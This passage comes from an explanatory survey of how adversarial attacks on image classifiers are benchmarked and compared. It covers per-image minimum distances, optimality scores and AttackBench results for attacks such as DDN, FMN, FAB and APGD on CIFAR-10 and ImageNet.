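| Attack A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.2750 | 0.815 |
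| Attack B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.926 |
| Attack C | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.2250 | 0.667 |
| Frontier | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.3375 | 1 |

B now ranks first, although A has the better mean. B's large distance on image 4 no longer counts against it, because nothing beyond 0.90 affects the score. C alone found the smallest distance on image 4, but it gets no credit for that. Image 4 is the hardest image, so it determines ε0 and its entry is zero for every attack. The score measures how close an attack comes to the frontier, not how much the attack contributes to it.

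With the cut-off, a failed run counts as zero removed area, so the evaluator doesn't have to make up a distance for it, as they would to compute a mean. But if every attack in the pool fails on the same image, the frontier never reaches zero and ε0 has no finite value.

Adding a single hard image can change the ranking even if every attack does equally well on it. Suppose we add a fifth image on which all three attacks find a distance of 3.00. This raises ε0 to 3.00 and the scores to 0.964 for A, 0.959 for B and 0.954 for C, which puts A ahead of B. The differences between the scores also shrink, because the same gaps in distance are now a smaller part of a larger area.

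An attack's score also depends on which other attacks are in the pool. Without C, the frontier reaches zero at 1.00, and A's score is 0.35/0.4125, or 0.848. Adding C lowers A's score to 0.815, although A's distances haven't changed. Cinà and colleagues therefore recalculate every score when AttackBench gains an attack.

Adding an attack to the pool can also raise another attack's score. Suppose the pool's minima on three images are 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0. One attack in the pool finds distances of 0.1, 1.8 and 2.0, which give it a score of 0.72. If a new attack lowers the third minimum to 1.0, ε0 also drops to 1.0. The old attack's score then rises to 1, even though its distances are now far too large on two of the three images. With thousands of test images, few are likely to lie exactly at ε0, so this effect should usually be much smaller.

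A score of 1 means that no attack in the pool did better within the range that counts, but the attack may still have missed the minimal adversarial distance. In a pool of one, even an attack that adds random noise scores 1, because its own curve is the frontier. Cinà and colleagues call the pool's result an "empirical lower bound", but it bounds only the distances these attacks found, and the true minimal distances may be smaller.

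### What the pool must satisfy

The guarantee assumes that every distance belongs to a real adversarial example, and a single false entry can invalidate it. Suppose B fails on image 4 and returns the original image unchanged, at a distance of 0. If the evaluator accepts it, the pool's mean drops from 0.5625 to 0.3375, and A's score falls from 0.815 to 0.381. Running more attacks can't correct this, because no valid distance on this image is smaller than 0. The false entry also makes the model look less robust than it is, whereas a weak attack makes it look more robust.

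The evaluator therefore has to re-check the label, pixel range and distance of every candidate before taking the minimum.

Re-checking is straightforward only if the model always gives the same image the same label. If a model has a random component and mislabels a harmless image 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), which set the rules for a contest scored by the smallest result for each image, required every classifier to be deterministic.

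The attacks in a pool also need to have different weaknesses. FMN and untargeted Carlini–Wagner both miss the nearer class on the model with straight margins, so pooling them doesn't find it either. Gradient masking is more serious because it can make every gradient-based attack fail on the same images. Agreement among ten such attacks is then weak evidence that no closer adversarial example exists.

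Even a varied pool of attacks can't show for certain which of two models is more robust. If the smallest distances found are 0.6 for one model and 0.5 for the other, the true minimum distances might be 0.4 and 0.5, which would reverse the ranking. The comparison is reliable only if the pool's error is small or similar on both models.

### A check against exact distances

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, measured this error on networks small enough for an exact solver, MIPVerify, to find the nearest adversarial example. They ran seven attacks in ℓ∞, one of which only adds random noise, on 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, using nine networks per dataset with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. On average over the networks, the pool's mean distance was 4.09% above the exact one on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10, while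 the best single attack was 10.90% and 6.11% above. These results come from favourable conditions. The CIFAR-10 networks with standard training classified only 48% to 56% of images correctly, and Marro and Lombardi excluded the cases in which the solver did not reach a tight answer, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. The pool's error is unknown on those cases and on networks of ordinary size.

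The error also varied between networks. On one MNIST architecture, it was 4.52% after standard training and 8.76% after adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples. Dividing the adversarially trained network's measured distance by the standard network's would therefore overstate the benefit of adversarial training by about 4%.

The Brendel–Bethge attack is a real example of an attack like C. With Marro and Lombardi's faster settings on CIFAR-10, its mean distance was 50.64% too large, worse than that of any other attack except random noise. But removing it from the pool raised the pool's error from 2.04% to 4.08%, slightly more than removing DeepFool, the best single attack, which raised the error to 4.00%. Removing the fast gradient sign method left it at 2.04%.

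On CIFAR-10, Marro and Lombardi's faster settings gave a slightly better pool than the settings they had chosen for strength, at 2.04% against 2.21%. They changed the settings of the same attacks instead of adding runs to the pool, so this result is consistent with the rule that adding attacks can't hurt. Taking the smallest result per image across both sets of runs would have given distances no larger than those from either set alone.

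Marro and Lombardi also found that the pool's distances rose almost linearly with the exact ones. A linear fit explained 99.2% of the variance on MNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10 with the strong settings. They suggest using such a fit to correct the overestimate. But a corrected distance is not an upper bound, since it can fall below the true value. The fit also requires exact distances for comparable images and networks.

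Exact distances are hard to compute in general. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, even for networks built only from sums, multiplications by constants and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a practical amount of time.

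### Early uses

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) used the per-sample minimum to test a new classifier. Besides attacks that relied on the model's gradients, the pool included some that used only the predicted label, so gradient masking could not affect them. Others estimated gradients from the model's output scores, or computed a change on a substitute model and searched for the smallest multiple of it that fooled the target.

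They also wrote an attack for their own classifier, which learns a separate model of the images in each class. The attack repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards an image typical of the most likely wrong class. Once the label changes, two binary searches reduce the size of the perturbation.

Schott and colleagues shortened some of the changes after the attacks had finished. Two of their models first turn every pixel black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. If an attack had raised a pixel from 0.1 to 0.9, they could lower it to 0.5 without affecting the model's output, which cuts the change from 0.8 to 0.4. The shortened change still fools the model, so it is as valid a candidate for the minimum as any attack's direct output.

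Their ℓ∞ curves cross, so a budget of 0.3 favours the defence by Madry and colleagues, while 0.35 would have favoured the black-and-white version of the new classifier. The classifier's developers could not rule out more effective attacks, and said they would release the trained model for others to test.

Contest organisers took up the per-sample minimum in the same year. In a 2017 contest, attackers could not query the models they were trying to fool. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the best defences correctly classified more than 90% of the adversarial images from all attacks. According to the paper, this is an average-case result, and an adversary could still fool the models by finding the right examples. The best attacks fooled the defences up to 78% of the time overall, but no attack scored above 34% in its worst case.

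For the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, Brendel and colleagues let attacks query each model up to 1,000 times per image, though the model returned only a label. They scored a model by taking the smallest ℓ2 distance that any of the current top five attacks had found for each image, and then the median over all images:

score(m) = median over images x of [min d_a(x) over the top five attacks a]

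If the top attacks had found the distances in the four-image example, the model's score would have been 0.525, with or without C.

Brendel and colleagues chose the median to limit the influence of outliers. When an attack failed, they planned to substitute a uniform grey image for its result. The model gives the grey image some label, so that image is an adversarial example for images of every other class, though usually a distant one.

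The attacks had a different scoring rule. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the entry that came second in the targeted track, gives an attack's score as its median distance over 200 images and the top five models. An attack like C would rank last by this rule, with a median of 0.725 against 0.65 for A and 0.525 for B, even if it greatly reduced the smallest distance found for a few difficult images.

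A model's score depended on the current top five attacks, so it could change even if the model didn't. For the final ranking, the organisers therefore planned to start again with all models and attacks. They would test every combination on 10 images, drop the worse half of the submissions and repeat with more images, until they could score the last ten models and attacks on 500 secret images.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) presents the defence that won the contest, out of about 2,000 submissions. On average, the attacks needed changes 11.41% larger in ℓ2 to fool it than the runner-up. Both averages are based on upper bounds on the smallest change that would fool each defence, so the true margin could be larger or smaller.

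## Comparisons made by the attacks' own authors

The researchers who introduced DDN, the Brendel–Bethge attack, FAB, FMN and ALMA each compared their attack with older ones. They chose the models, the number of steps and the settings of the competing attacks. Rony and colleagues tested DDN, Croce and Hein tested FAB, and Pintor and colleagues tested FMN. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Brendel–Bethge attack.

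| New attack | Models | Norms | Images per model | Steps for the new attack | Main statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 8 | ℓ2 | 1,000 | 100, 300 or 1,000 | success rate, mean and median distance |
| Brendel–Bethge | 6 | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 in the tests of settings | median distance; for ℓ∞, accuracy at one budget |
| FAB | 9 | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 500 or 1,000 | 100 or 300, with up to 100 restarts | accuracy at five budgets, mean distance |
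| FMN | 9 | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 | median distance; on ImageNet, success rate |

All four comparisons use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and some version of ImageNet, as does the one for ALMA in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. ALMA's developers compared it with attacks designed for each distance measure, so its competitors differ between measures. They claim less than the other attacks' developers do, reporting "competitive" results with similar or less computation.

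### Distance and cost

Rony and colleagues wanted their attack, DDN, to match Carlini–Wagner with far less computation. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they ran Carlini–Wagner with nine values of its constant c and up to 10,000 iterations for each, which took more than 35 hours. DDN with 100 iterations took about ten minutes and had a smaller mean distance (0.383 against 0.469). On MNIST, Carlini–Wagner had a slightly smaller mean distance than DDN with 1,000 iterations (1.396 against 1.424), but it needed about 54,000 gradient computations.

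The DDN paper limited Carlini–Wagner to 100 iterations and tuned its settings for each dataset, while keeping DDN's settings the same throughout. DDN still found smaller distances on all three datasets. The paper's targeted comparison on ImageNet is weaker evidence, because the figure for the long Carlini–Wagner run was taken from Carlini and Wagner's paper rather than from a new run.

The size of the gain can depend heavily on the model. On the MNIST defence by Madry and colleagues, Brendel and colleagues report median ℓ2 distances of 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner, 1.59 for DDN and 1.15 for their own attack. On an MNIST network trained with the distillation defence, the medians were 1.09, 1.07 and 1.07. Brendel and colleagues say their attack did better than the others on every model, with one exception in targeted ℓ∞ runs, but its ℓ2 median on the distillation network equals DDN's to two decimals.

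In ℓ2, the Brendel–Bethge attack came close to its final distance after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. These counts exclude the search for good settings. Brendel and colleagues tried between one and 96 settings per attack, with five repetitions, and used the best setting at each point of the curve.

Pintor and colleagues timed a single query of each attack. On a CIFAR-10 model in ℓ2, a query took 24.1 milliseconds with DDN, 24.9 with FMN, 25.9 with Carlini–Wagner, 26.6 with Brendel–Bethge and 84.3 with FAB, which computes gradients for all classes. In ℓ∞, a query took 24.8 milliseconds with FMN and 61.3 with Brendel–Bethge.

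They also counted the queries each attack needed to come within 10% of the distance it reached after 1,000 queries. In untargeted ℓ2 runs, FMN needed 7 to 28 queries on five of the seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, about the same as DDN. On the Madry MNIST model, FMN needed 94 queries, while Brendel–Bethge needed 24.

This measure compares an attack only with its own final result, so an attack can count as converging quickly even if its final distance is large. On an MNIST network trained to be verifiably robust, FAB needed fewer queries than FMN in ℓ1 (569 versus 631), but its median distance was 109.4, compared with 1.96 for FMN.

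On ImageNet, Pintor and colleagues compared FMN only with the fixed-budget attack PGD, at one budget per norm. They tuned both attacks on 20 images and gave each 1,000 queries. On ResNet18, FMN succeeded on 38.4% of images in ℓ1, compared with 31.4% for PGD. The rates were 65.8% and 61.7% in ℓ2, and 55.2% and 51.0% in ℓ∞. On a second network, VGG16, FMN had the higher success rate in ℓ1 and ℓ2, and the two attacks tied at 49.0% in ℓ∞.

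### How one model can decide an average

Croce and Hein give the mean ℓ2 distance for six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | LRA | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
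| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

FAB's closest competitor on MNIST, LRA, came from the same researchers. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) developed it for ReLU networks in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. LRA does not use gradient descent, so it needs no carefully chosen step size.

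FAB has the smallest mean, or ties for it, in every row, but on five of the six models its mean is at most 0.01 below the best competitor's. The gap is larger only on the MNIST model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the same Madry defence on which Brendel and colleagues found their largest ℓ2 gain.

The figure of 1.76 also makes Carlini–Wagner look better than it was on that model, because the mean covers only successful runs. At a budget of 2.0, Carlini–Wagner left the model 64.4% accurate, while FAB with 100 restarts left it 0.2% accurate. At 3.0, accuracy under Carlini–Wagner was still 46.8%. If Carlini–Wagner had found an adversarial example for every image, the accuracies at the five tested budgets would imply a mean of at least 2.1. The reported mean is lower, so the attack must have failed outright on many images.

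Croce and Hein also counted how often each attack produced the lowest accuracy. They treated each combination of a model and a budget as one case and credited every attack in a tie. In ℓ2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB was best in 23 of 30 cases, PGD in 11, LRA in 9, Carlini–Wagner in 4 and DeepFool in 1. On average, accuracy under FAB was 0.13 percentage points above the lowest accuracy any attack reached, and accuracy under Carlini–Wagner was 9.65 points above it. Without the MNIST model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the Carlini–Wagner gap is 1.44 points.

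With this model included, FAB was best in 17 of 30 ℓ1 cases and EAD, a variant of Carlini–Wagner for ℓ1, was best in 13. Without it, EAD leads 13 to 12. EAD also found smaller mean distances than FAB on the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The means were 5.79 for EAD and 6.03 for FAB on the model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and 7.94 for EAD and 8.05 for FAB on the other.

FAB's worst result in ℓ∞ was on the same MNIST model. At a budget of 0.325, accuracy was 81.3% under FAB but 64.2% under DAA, a fixed-budget attack. An evaluator who used only FAB would have overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at least 17 points.

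On Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was best in 13 of 15 cases in ℓ∞ and 14 of 15 in ℓ2, while FAB was best in 12 of 15 in ℓ1. FAB's average gap to the best attack was small in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, at 0.96 and 1.53 points. The comparison omitted Carlini–Wagner, EAD and LRA because their code was incompatible with the models or they were too slow.

Croce and Hein gave PGD 150 iterations for every 100 of FAB's to match their computation, because a FAB iteration takes three passes through the network and a PGD iteration takes two. They did not match the computation of the other attacks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with 100 restarts took 12,093 seconds and Carlini–Wagner took 3,691. With ten restarts, FAB took 1,209 seconds and still reduced the average accuracy of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models in ℓ2 further than Carlini–Wagner did, to 36.4% compared with 45.1%.

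### What the averages hide about single images

On ImageNet, DDN with 1,000 iterations has a smaller mean distance than DeepFool (0.362 against 0.380). But DeepFool has the smaller median (0.266 against 0.319), and it used only 41 gradient computations. If DDN's distance had been no larger than DeepFool's on every image, its median could not be larger. Each attack must therefore have found the smaller distance on some images, although the mean and median don't show how many. DeepFool also found no adversarial example for 1.5% of the images.

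Rony and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and DDN on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and kept the smallest distance per image. On every model, the mean of these minima was below the mean of the best single attack, so no attack found the smallest distance on every image. The best single attack's mean was between 1.1% and 9.0% higher than the mean of the minima. The largest gap was on the Madry MNIST model, where DDN's mean was 1.844 and the mean of the minima was 1.692. Carlini–Wagner had the smallest mean on the two normally trained models, and DDN on the four adversarially trained ones.

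Pintor and colleagues give an example of such a difference, using one CIFAR-10 image of a ship. Most attacks caused it to be classified as an airplane, but FMN caused it to be classified as a dog with a much smaller change. They note that differences in the final class may explain some of the differences in distance.

FMN also found larger perturbations than other attacks in several comparisons. On the verifiably robust MNIST network, the median ℓ2 distance was 0.79 for DDN and 0.94 for FMN; in targeted runs, it was 1.33 and 1.85. In ℓ∞, Brendel–Bethge reached 0.402 on the same network and FMN 0.404, while on the Madry MNIST model they reached 0.330 and 0.339. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images may hinder FMN in its first steps.

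These medians are already based on per-sample minimums, because Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest result. They then repeated the comparison with a single choice of settings for all images. FMN now won more often overall, but DDN was ahead on three of the seven models in untargeted ℓ2 runs. The preferred attack may therefore depend on how many configurations an evaluator can run.

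### The same attack in different hands

Four of the research groups measured the Madry MNIST defence in ℓ2. Croce and Hein reported means, and the other three reported medians:

| Attack | DDN experiments | Brendel–Bethge experiments | FMN experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.11 | 3.24 | 4.22 |
| DDN | 1.90 | 1.59 | 1.71 |
| Brendel–Bethge | – | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| FAB | – | – | 1.36 |
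| FMN | – | – | 1.23 |

The median for Carlini–Wagner is twice as large in the FMN experiments as in the DDN experiments. Rony and colleagues allowed 10,000 iterations for each value of c, while Pintor and colleagues allowed 250, enough to reach their minimum of 1,000 queries. The shorter runs probably explain much of the difference, but the two groups also used different code.

FMN's result in the last column, 1.23, is lower than the 1.34 for Brendel–Bethge but higher than the 1.15 that Brendel and colleagues had published for their own attack. Brendel and colleagues started the attack from the closest image that the model assigned to another class and repeated each run five times, while Pintor and colleagues started it from a randomly chosen image of another class and used three starting points. Wieland Brendel is an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the attack is unlikely to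 explain the weaker result. The two groups may also have used different test images.

The order of two older attacks can also change between papers. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues found a median perturbation norm of 0.32 for DDN and 0.40 for Carlini–Wagner. Brendel and colleagues, who attacked a different network and tuned Carlini–Wagner over many more settings, found 0.24 for DDN and 0.14 for Carlini–Wagner.

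These experiments are good evidence that each new attack can find smaller distances, or similar ones with less computation, on the models its developers tested. They can't show how much worse the older attacks are, because the older attacks' results depend on how much time and tuning the developers gave them.

DDN had one early test under rules its developers did not write, the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Rony and colleagues report that their methods came first among untargeted attacks and third among targeted ones. Attackers in the challenge had no access to the models' gradients, so the result is only weak evidence of how well DDN performs in its usual setting, where it has that access.

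Later independent tests did not confirm a fixed ranking. Marro and Lombardi compared the attacks' results with exact distances on CIFAR-10, and under the faster settings DeepFool ranked first and Brendel–Bethge next to last. Cinà and colleagues ran every attack in AttackBench against the same set of models, so the attacks' developers did not choose the test conditions.

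## Benchmarks that give every attack the same budget

AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, compares all attacks under the same rules instead of relying on the developers' separate comparisons. It tests 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, and allows each attack at most 2,000 queries per image.

Most of the attacks exist in several versions because programmers have rewritten them for different libraries. Cinà and colleagues took the versions from six libraries and added the developers' own code where they could get it. This gave them 102 implementations, counting a version twice if it works in two norms: 6 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞.

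| Model | Training or defence | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (CIFAR-10) | no defence | 94.8% |
| C2 (CIFAR-10) | certified defence, trained so that its robustness can be proved | 39.0% |
| C3 (CIFAR-10) | adversarial training meant to carry over to unseen attacks | 89.9% |
| C4 (CIFAR-10) | defence that obscures the model's gradients | 65.5% |
| C5 (CIFAR-10) | adversarial training with extra data | 92.4% |
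| I1 (ImageNet) | no defence | 76.1% |
| I2, I3, I4 (ImageNet) | three versions of adversarial training | 54.8%, 68.6%, 72.6% |

The attacks ran on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 random ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, all 102 implementations ran against all five models, which makes 510 experiments. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues left out some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10. They ran 35 implementations there, or 140 experiments. (The paper also gives a total of 815, which does not match these figures.)

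### How the query counter stops an attack

AttackBench enforces the limit without changing any attack's code. It wraps the model in code that counts the forward and backward passes for each image. Once an image has used its 2,000 queries, the wrapper replaces the model's output with a correct prediction and sets the gradient to zero. The attack then runs to its end without an error, but it can't find any more adversarial examples for that image. Images in the same batch may reach the limit at different times, so the wrapper treats each one separately.

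The false predictions can make an attack move in the wrong direction. DDN, for example, lengthens its perturbation whenever the model classifies the image correctly, so after the cut-off it would keep moving away from the original image. This does not affect the result, because the wrapper has already saved the smallest adversarial perturbation from the run.

Saving the best point also helps attacks that never reach the limit. Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.42 in its 900th iteration but ends on one at 0.47. Many implementations return the last point, but AttackBench records 0.42. An evaluator who runs the same code without the wrapper may therefore get larger distances than those in the benchmark.

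Every implementation kept its default settings except most versions of Carlini–Wagner, which by default take 10,000 steps for each value of the constant c that they try. Cinà and colleagues fitted the whole search, including the steps for each c, into 2,000 queries. If such a version tried nine values of c, each would get about 111 iterations. The best ℓ2 version of Carlini–Wagner averages 81.8% on the CIFAR-10 models, but because the attack was shortened so much, this score doesn't show how it would rank at its usual length.

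The attacks share a limit of 2,000 queries per image, but they don't all use it up. In ℓ2 on C1, the Foolbox library's version of DDN made 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image. The original version of targeted APGD made 579 and 536 and got a slightly higher score. Foolbox's DeepFool made only 81 and 80, because it stops at its first success. The ranking therefore measures what attacks achieve within the limit, not how efficiently they use each query.

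### The leaders in each norm

AttackBench ranks attacks by their optimality score, averaged over the models for each dataset. As before, the score compares the area that one attack removes under the robustness curve with the area that the whole pool removes. These are the two best attacks in each norm:

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
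| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN, 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | – | DDN, 98.6% | targeted APGD, 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD, 99.2% | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adds momentum and adjusts its step size automatically. The ℓ1 entries are for a variant adapted to that norm. APGD's high scores show that a fixed-budget attack combined with a search over budgets can compete with attacks designed to minimise the distance.

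All AttackBench runs are untargeted, although targeted APGD tries several wrong classes in turn. Other attacks might also improve if they did the same, but AttackBench did not test this.

The score does not include running time. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD's score is 0.7 percentage points higher than PDPGD's, but its reported runtime is about three times as long (1,086 seconds against 339). DDN and APGD tie in ℓ2, but on C5 the reported runtime was 278 seconds for DDN and 709 for APGD.

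The gap between targeted and ordinary APGD in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 is too small to rely on. When Cinà and colleagues repeated the test with one image per batch instead of 128, the order reversed, with APGD at 98.5% and targeted APGD at 97.7%. PDPGD also rose from 90.8% to 94.6%. In principle, batch size does not affect how an attack searches, so shifts of this size suggest caution about small differences elsewhere in the rankings.

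Six people who worked on AttackBench also helped to develop attacks it ranks, so they had an interest in how those attacks performed. Antonio Cinà and Maura Pintor helped to develop σ-zero, Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed helped to develop DDN and ALMA, and Pintor, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli developed FMN with Wieland Brendel. Default settings and a common query limit leave less room for favouring an attack than a developer's own comparison does, but the choice of models and of the limit can still help some attacks more than others.

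### Scores on single models

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) concludes that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently outperform the other attacks in its benchmark. The scores for individual models fully support this only for σ-zero. The table gives the best implementation on each model.

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | σ-zero, 97.2% | ALMA, 97.3% | targeted APGD, 98.9% | targeted APGD, 99.5% |
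| C2 | σ-zero, 99.3% | PDPGD, 91.0% | DDN, 88.7% | APGD, 97.8% |
| C3 | σ-zero, 99.2% | FMN, 94.4% | DDN, 98.0% | APGD, 99.0% |
| C4 | σ-zero, 96.7% | targeted APGD, 92.9% | APGD, 95.8% | APGD, 95.8% |
| C5 | σ-zero, 99.8% | targeted APGD, 96.9% | ALMA, 98.4% | targeted APGD, 99.8% |
| I1 | σ-zero, 99.6% | PDPGD, 98.3% | DDN, 99.4% | targeted APGD, 99.4% |
| I2 | σ-zero, 99.9% | APGD, 99.4% | DDN, 98.5% | targeted APGD, 98.7% |
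| I3 | σ-zero, 99.9% | APGD, 99.2% | DDN, 98.4% | targeted APGD, 99.3% |
| I4 | σ-zero, 99.9% | APGD, 98.8% | DDN, 98.2% | targeted APGD, 99.3% |

σ-zero leads on all nine models, and some version of APGD leads on all nine in ℓ∞. The other two norms are less settled. PDPGD has the best ℓ1 average on CIFAR-10 but leads on only one of the five models. It wins the average because it does fairly well everywhere, with scores from 89.9% to 96.7%.

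DDN leads in ℓ2 on every ImageNet model, but on CIFAR-10 four different attacks lead on the five models. The tied averages of DDN and APGD come from quite different scores:

| ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (Foolbox version) | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 96.6% | 92.9% |
| APGD (original version) | 97.9% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 92.8% | 96.0% | 92.9% |

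The two attacks are within 1.3 points of each other on three of the models, but DDN is 7.6 points ahead on C2 and APGD is 9.6 points ahead on C4. Without C4, DDN would lead on average by 95.3% to 92.9%, and without C2, APGD would lead by 95.8% to 93.9%. The tie therefore depends on which five models Cinà and colleagues chose, and it doesn't mean that the attacks are interchangeable. The original version of APGD ties for first on average, although it leads on none of the five models and ranks tenth of 42 implementations on C2.

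A single model can greatly change an attack's ranking. AdvLib's version of FAB averages 94.0% on C1, C2, C3 and C5, second only to DDN. But it almost completely fails on C4, whose gradients are hard to use, so it isn't among the five best attacks overall.

ALMA's scores vary widely even without C4. It scores 98.9% on C1 and 98.4% on C5, where it ranks first, but 82.8% on C2 and 62.5% on C3. On C3 it succeeded on every image but ranks thirtieth of 42, so it must have returned perturbations that were larger than necessary.

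ALMA's low score on C3 may be partly due to the small scale of the distances. Cinà and colleagues plot the ℓ2 curves for this model up to a distance of about 0.12, compared with about 3 for C5. An average error of 0.02 would barely affect a score on C5 but would equal a sixth of the plotted range on C3. Default settings that work well at distances near 1 may be too coarse for C3. The benchmark did not vary ALMA's settings, so it did not test this explanation.

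These scores also set a minimum for the score of a pool of attacks. If an evaluator ran both DDN and APGD and kept the smaller distance for each image, the pair would score at least as high on each model as the better of the two attacks. Its average would be at least 94.8%, compared with 92.9% for either attack alone. Adding ALMA would raise this minimum to 95.3%, because ALMA scores higher than both on C1 and C5. The pools' true scores could be higher, but two attacks take up to 4,000 queries per image and three take up to 6,000.

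### What a score below 100% proves

None of the 36 leading scores reaches 100%, so for each model and norm, even the best implementation failed to find the smallest known distance on at least one image. Cinà and colleagues take this as a sign that combining attacks can improve robustness evaluations.

However, the winner on that image may be another version of the same attack. The ℓ2 pool contains several versions of DDN, and one can lose to another because their code differs. A score of 98% for one version of DDN therefore doesn't prove that a different algorithm found a smaller distance.

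The scores also don't show how many images an attack lost on, or by how much. Suppose the smallest known distance is 0.5 on 100 images and 1.0 on one more, so the frontier reaches zero at 1.0. The pool removes 0.5 on each of the 100 images, or 50 in total. One attack finds 0.51 on all 100 images, so it never matches the smallest known distance on any of them, but it removes 49 and scores 98%. A second attack finds exactly 0.5 on 98 images and fails on the other two, and it also removes 49 and scores 98%.

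The first attack gives a close estimate for every image, while the second gives the best known estimate for most images but is unreliable on the rest. If an evaluator took the smaller result for each image, the second attack would supply 98 of the results and the first the other two, and the average distance would be 0.5002.

APGD removes a larger area than DDN on C4, so it must have found a smaller distance than DDN on at least one image there. Likewise, DDN must have found a smaller distance than APGD on at least one image for C2. But these scores don't show whether each attack found the smaller distance on some images for the same model, since APGD could have done so on every image for C4.

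If two attacks' robustness curves cross, with one fooling more images at a budget of 0.3 and the other fooling more at 0.6, then each attack found a smaller distance than the other on at least one image. The curves still wouldn't show how many images each attack found the smaller distance on.

Cinà and colleagues do not report how often each attack found the smallest distance for an image, either in the conference paper or in its extended version. The project page by Cinà, Rony and Pintor describes the best attack as the one that produces the most minimally perturbed examples, but it gives no such counts either. The ranking uses areas under curves, so an attack could find the smallest distance on most images and still rank below one whose distances are slightly too large on every image. AttackBench's result files store a distance for each image, so anyone who has the files for two attacks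 can count how often each one found the smaller distance.

Scores are less trustworthy for attacks that often fail. One library's version of APGD made a single forward pass and no backward pass on C1 in ℓ2. Its success rate of 5.2% equals the share of images that C1 misclassifies without any attack, so the formula should give it a score of zero, but Cinà and colleagues list its score as 66.2%.

The figures for VFGA, a fast ℓ0 attack that stops early, are also inconsistent. It succeeded on 63.6% of the ImageNet images and has an average score of 71.2% in the main results, but the scores printed with the curves for the four models average 46.9%. DDN, APGD and ALMA succeeded on every image in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, so this doubt doesn't apply to their scores.

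The higher scores on ImageNet don't mean that the attacks came closer to the minimal adversarial distance there. The ℓ2 pool had 42 implementations on CIFAR-10 but only nine on ImageNet, and a smaller pool is usually easier to match. The ImageNet pool can be easier to match even though Cinà and colleagues dropped implementations that had done badly on average.

### Attacks assembled from interchangeable parts

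A ranking of published attacks can't easily show why one did better, because any two of them usually differ in several ways. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took eight known attacks apart and recombined their parts:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's loss, the difference of logits ratio, or only the logit of the correct class |
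| Weighting of the gradients | DeepFool's formula, the formula of an older ℓ0 attack called JSMA, or none |
| Norm that shapes each step | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| Random starting point | yes or no |
| Carlini and Wagner's change of variable | yes or no |
| Rule for updating the image | plain gradient steps, Adam, APGD's rule or FAB's rule |

There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 combinations, of which 568 were new.

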